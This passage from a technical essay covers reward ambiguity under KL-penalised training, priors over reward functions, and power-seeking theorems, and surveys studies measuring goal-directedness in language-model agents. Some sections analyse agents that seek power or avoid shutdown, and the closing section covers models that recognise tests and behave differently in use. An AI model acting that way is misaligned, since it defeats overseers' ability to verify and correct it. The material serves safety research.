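An observer who knows $\beta$ and both models can calculate the first term. The second could be any function of the prompt, so the policy determines the reward only up to such a function. Adding a function of the prompt is potential shaping in a one-step MDP where the prompt is the state and the response is the action. For example, suppose two responses to a prompt were equally likely in the reference model and have probabilities of 90% and 10% after training. With $\beta=0.1$, their rewards differ by $0.1\log 9\approx 0.22$. But adding 1,000 to the reward of every response to a question about cooking would produce the same model. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the model can't influence which prompts it receives. If it could,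 a model that maximised the larger reward could get more of it by steering conversations towards cooking.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the formula to argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. They treat the reference model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, which makes the optimal policy a posterior distribution. One can still write the objective as an expected reward, but that reward is

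$$r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

which changes as the policy changes. It is therefore not a fixed point in the space of rewards, and the genericity theorems for MDPs don't apply to it. Korbak and colleagues also note that dropping the penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They infer that the penalty explains the success of the usual recipe better than reward maximisation does.

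If the reference model makes one response a million times less likely than another, the rarer response needs a reward advantage of about $13.8\beta$ to become equally likely. The trained model's choices therefore reflect the text it learned from as well as the reward. An observer who attributes every preference to the reward will infer goals that nobody trained into the model.

All this describes the ideal policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula an idealised calculation for a finite set of actions, which real training only approximates. Dymetman showed, for pass-or-fail rewards, that a model that can't represent the ideal policy may almost always give the same answer when $\beta$ is small.

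### Where a density might come from

The density premise is weak in one respect, because any density satisfies it, however sharply peaked. Suppose a designer chooses the reward $(0.9,0,1)$, which makes staying and going tie exactly at $\gamma=0.9$, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $10^{-9}$ then disturb each entry. The probability of a tie falls from one to zero, and staying and going are each uniquely optimal with probability 1/2. But the gap between them is almost certainly below $10^{-8}$, so uniqueness is guaranteed even though the agent loses practically nothing by choosing either action.

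The premise is much harder to satisfy when the states contain details that training teaches an agent to ignore. If the state records the day of the week, for example, the rewards that don't depend on the day form a lower-dimensional subspace, so any density on the whole space gives them probability zero. Taking "depends on the day of the week" as property $G$, we would conclude that almost every trained agent has a goal with this property. It is more sensible to reject the density, since an agent that received the same rewards every day had no reason to learn to distinguish the days. We could instead put a density on the subspace, but we would then be using facts about training to choose the space.

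How often ties occur also depends on the source of the reward. A reward model starts from random weights and gives scores on a fine scale, so exact ties between different responses should be rare, whereas a program that marks answers right or wrong routinely produces them.

### Simplicity priors

A simplicity prior expresses the idea that training favours simple goals. It gives each reward function a probability that roughly halves with each extra bit of length in the programs that compute it. There are only countably many programs, so all of the probability falls on a countable set of rewards, which is a null set. A theorem about almost all rewards therefore implies nothing about a goal drawn from such a prior, and its exceptions may be quite likely.

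For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent whole numbers, each equal to $k$ with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ for $k=0,1,2,\dots$ All three are equal with probability 1/7, so the three-number example has an exact tie at least 14% of the time at every discount factor. Average and Blackwell optimality disagree when $a=c$ but $b$ differs, which happens with probability 4/21, or about 19%. Both probabilities would be zero if $a$, $b$ and $c$ had a joint density.

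The counting arguments about power need no density, and Turner has used one to derive a bound for simplicity priors. Suppose a permutation $\phi$ of the states turns every reward that favours shutdown, say, into one that favours staying on. Given a program for the first reward, we can write a program for the second by adding instructions to permute the states. If the additions take $k$ bits, then

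$$P(\text{favours staying on})\;\ge\;2^{-k}\,P(\text{favours shutdown}).$$

Simple goals that lead an agent to avoid power therefore always have variants that are not much more complex and lead it to seek power. Turner concludes that power-seeking has a non-negligible probability under a simplicity prior.

The guarantee is weak, since the factor $2^{-k}$ is only about one in a million when $k=20$. Turner expects the true probability to be much higher, because many permutations would work, each contributing its own rewards. But some programming languages could make the rewards that avoid power especially short to write. Turner also corrected an early version of the argument, which had treated $k$ as independent of the environment. A program can find a suitable permutation by searching through all of them, but it needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts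 toward $k$. The bound is therefore weaker in complex environments. Turner no longer endorses the broader speculation about AI risk that accompanied this argument, although he still considers the technical explanations correct.

### Permuting a goal keeps its generic properties

Even if the optimality and density premises are both true, we can't use a property $G$ of almost all rewards to distinguish benign goals from harmful ones. Permuting the states maps null sets to null sets, so for almost every reward, every member of its orbit has $G$, as with the agreement of average and Blackwell optimality. If one member gives the highest value to a good outcome and the lowest to a disaster, another member swaps those two values, and both have $G$. Permutations also map meagre sets to meagre sets, so the same is true if "almost all" is meant in the sense of Baire category.

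If every density gives $G$ probability one, learning that an agent's reward has property $G$ does not change the probability that its goal is benign, because an event that was already certain is not evidence for anything.

The one kind of exception is a desirable goal defined by an equation, because such goals can themselves form a null set. An engineer might want an agent to be exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on. In the three-number example, this means $g=0$, and an equation likewise defines indifference between any two fixed courses of action with different visit distributions. Such indifference has probability zero under any distribution with a density. The genericity theorem therefore matters for safety here, because it shows that exact indifference won't arise by chance and someone has to design it. But an agent that isn't indifferent may prefer either option,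 and near-indifference can still be likely.

To predict which options a trained agent will tend to prefer, we need either a majority of reward functions that favor those options, with a justified rule for weighting the functions, or facts about the agent's environment and training. Tarsney, for example, expects results about power to be more predictive if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Theorems about typical reward functions cannot establish whether agents will have such opportunities.

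### Measuring the goals of trained models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the language model GPT-OSS-20B acts as if its goal is to reach a target square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. An action counted as correct if it lay on any shortest path, which matters because an open grid has many paths tied for shortest.

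The model chose a correct action 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was always correct in grids without extra walls, compared with 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the target, made no statistically significant difference. So when the experimenters moved the target, the model's behaviour followed it, as one would expect of an agent whose goal was to reach the target.

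Another test added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves were towards the key. A third type of grid had two equally short paths to the target, with a useless key on one of them. In these grids, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the target in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key.

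A reward for reaching the target leaves those two paths tied, so it can't explain a preference between them, but a small extra reward for keys would. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and doesn't fully suppress this association. Under the formula for KL-penalised training, responses with equal reward keep the odds they had in the reference model, so such an association could survive training. Behaviour in these grids can't show whether the model learned to value keys or only kept a habit of this sort.

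An agent may also make mistakes because it represents its surroundings inaccurately. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network (a probe) to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells and usually placed the agent and the target within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

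This evidence is suggestive but limited. In most positions one or two of the four moves are optimal, so some of the model's errors would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves fit the real grid (86.9%) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%). The model's choices changed only when the experimenters changed activations in all layers at once, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the map the probe finds.

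If an agent's beliefs can be wrong, they are another free parameter in the optimality premise. An agent with reward $(1,0,1)$ at $\gamma=0.9$ should stay, but it will go if it believes that state 1 gives a reward of 1.2. An observer who assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct will infer the wrong sign of $g$. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity, including which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its model of the world.

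Poor performance can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to pursue a given goal. On four tasks that required models to combine several capabilities, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did worse than their capabilities allowed. For those models, the optimality premise was false even after accounting for their limited abilities, at least if their goal was the one in the instructions.

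Other researchers try to reconstruct the reward itself by applying inverse reinforcement learning to fine-tuned language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) identifies the ambiguity of the reward as a central limitation of such methods. Its own method gives special attention to failures instead of treating all pairs of responses equally, and the paper reports sharper and more stable reconstructions. However, a method can be stable because it always chooses the same member of an invariance class. Showing that this member is the right one would require evidence that separates the candidates, such as behaviour in a different environment.

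Amin and Singh proved that an observer with enough control over the environment can, in principle, get that evidence for optimal agents whose rewards depend on states. Arghal and colleagues doubt that the necessary assumptions hold for language models. The agent would have to maximise the same reward perfectly in every environment the observer builds, including unfamiliar ones.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identification theorems usually assume that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. A model that can recognise a test can violate this assumption. Suppose every state has two copies, one "in a test" and one "in use", with no way to move between them. Any reward on the in-use copies is then consistent with any behaviour on the test copies, so even unlimited testing reveals nothing about what the model will do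 in use. Assuming that the reward is the same on both copies would solve the problem, but this confines the reward to a null set, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the model was trained or how it works inside.
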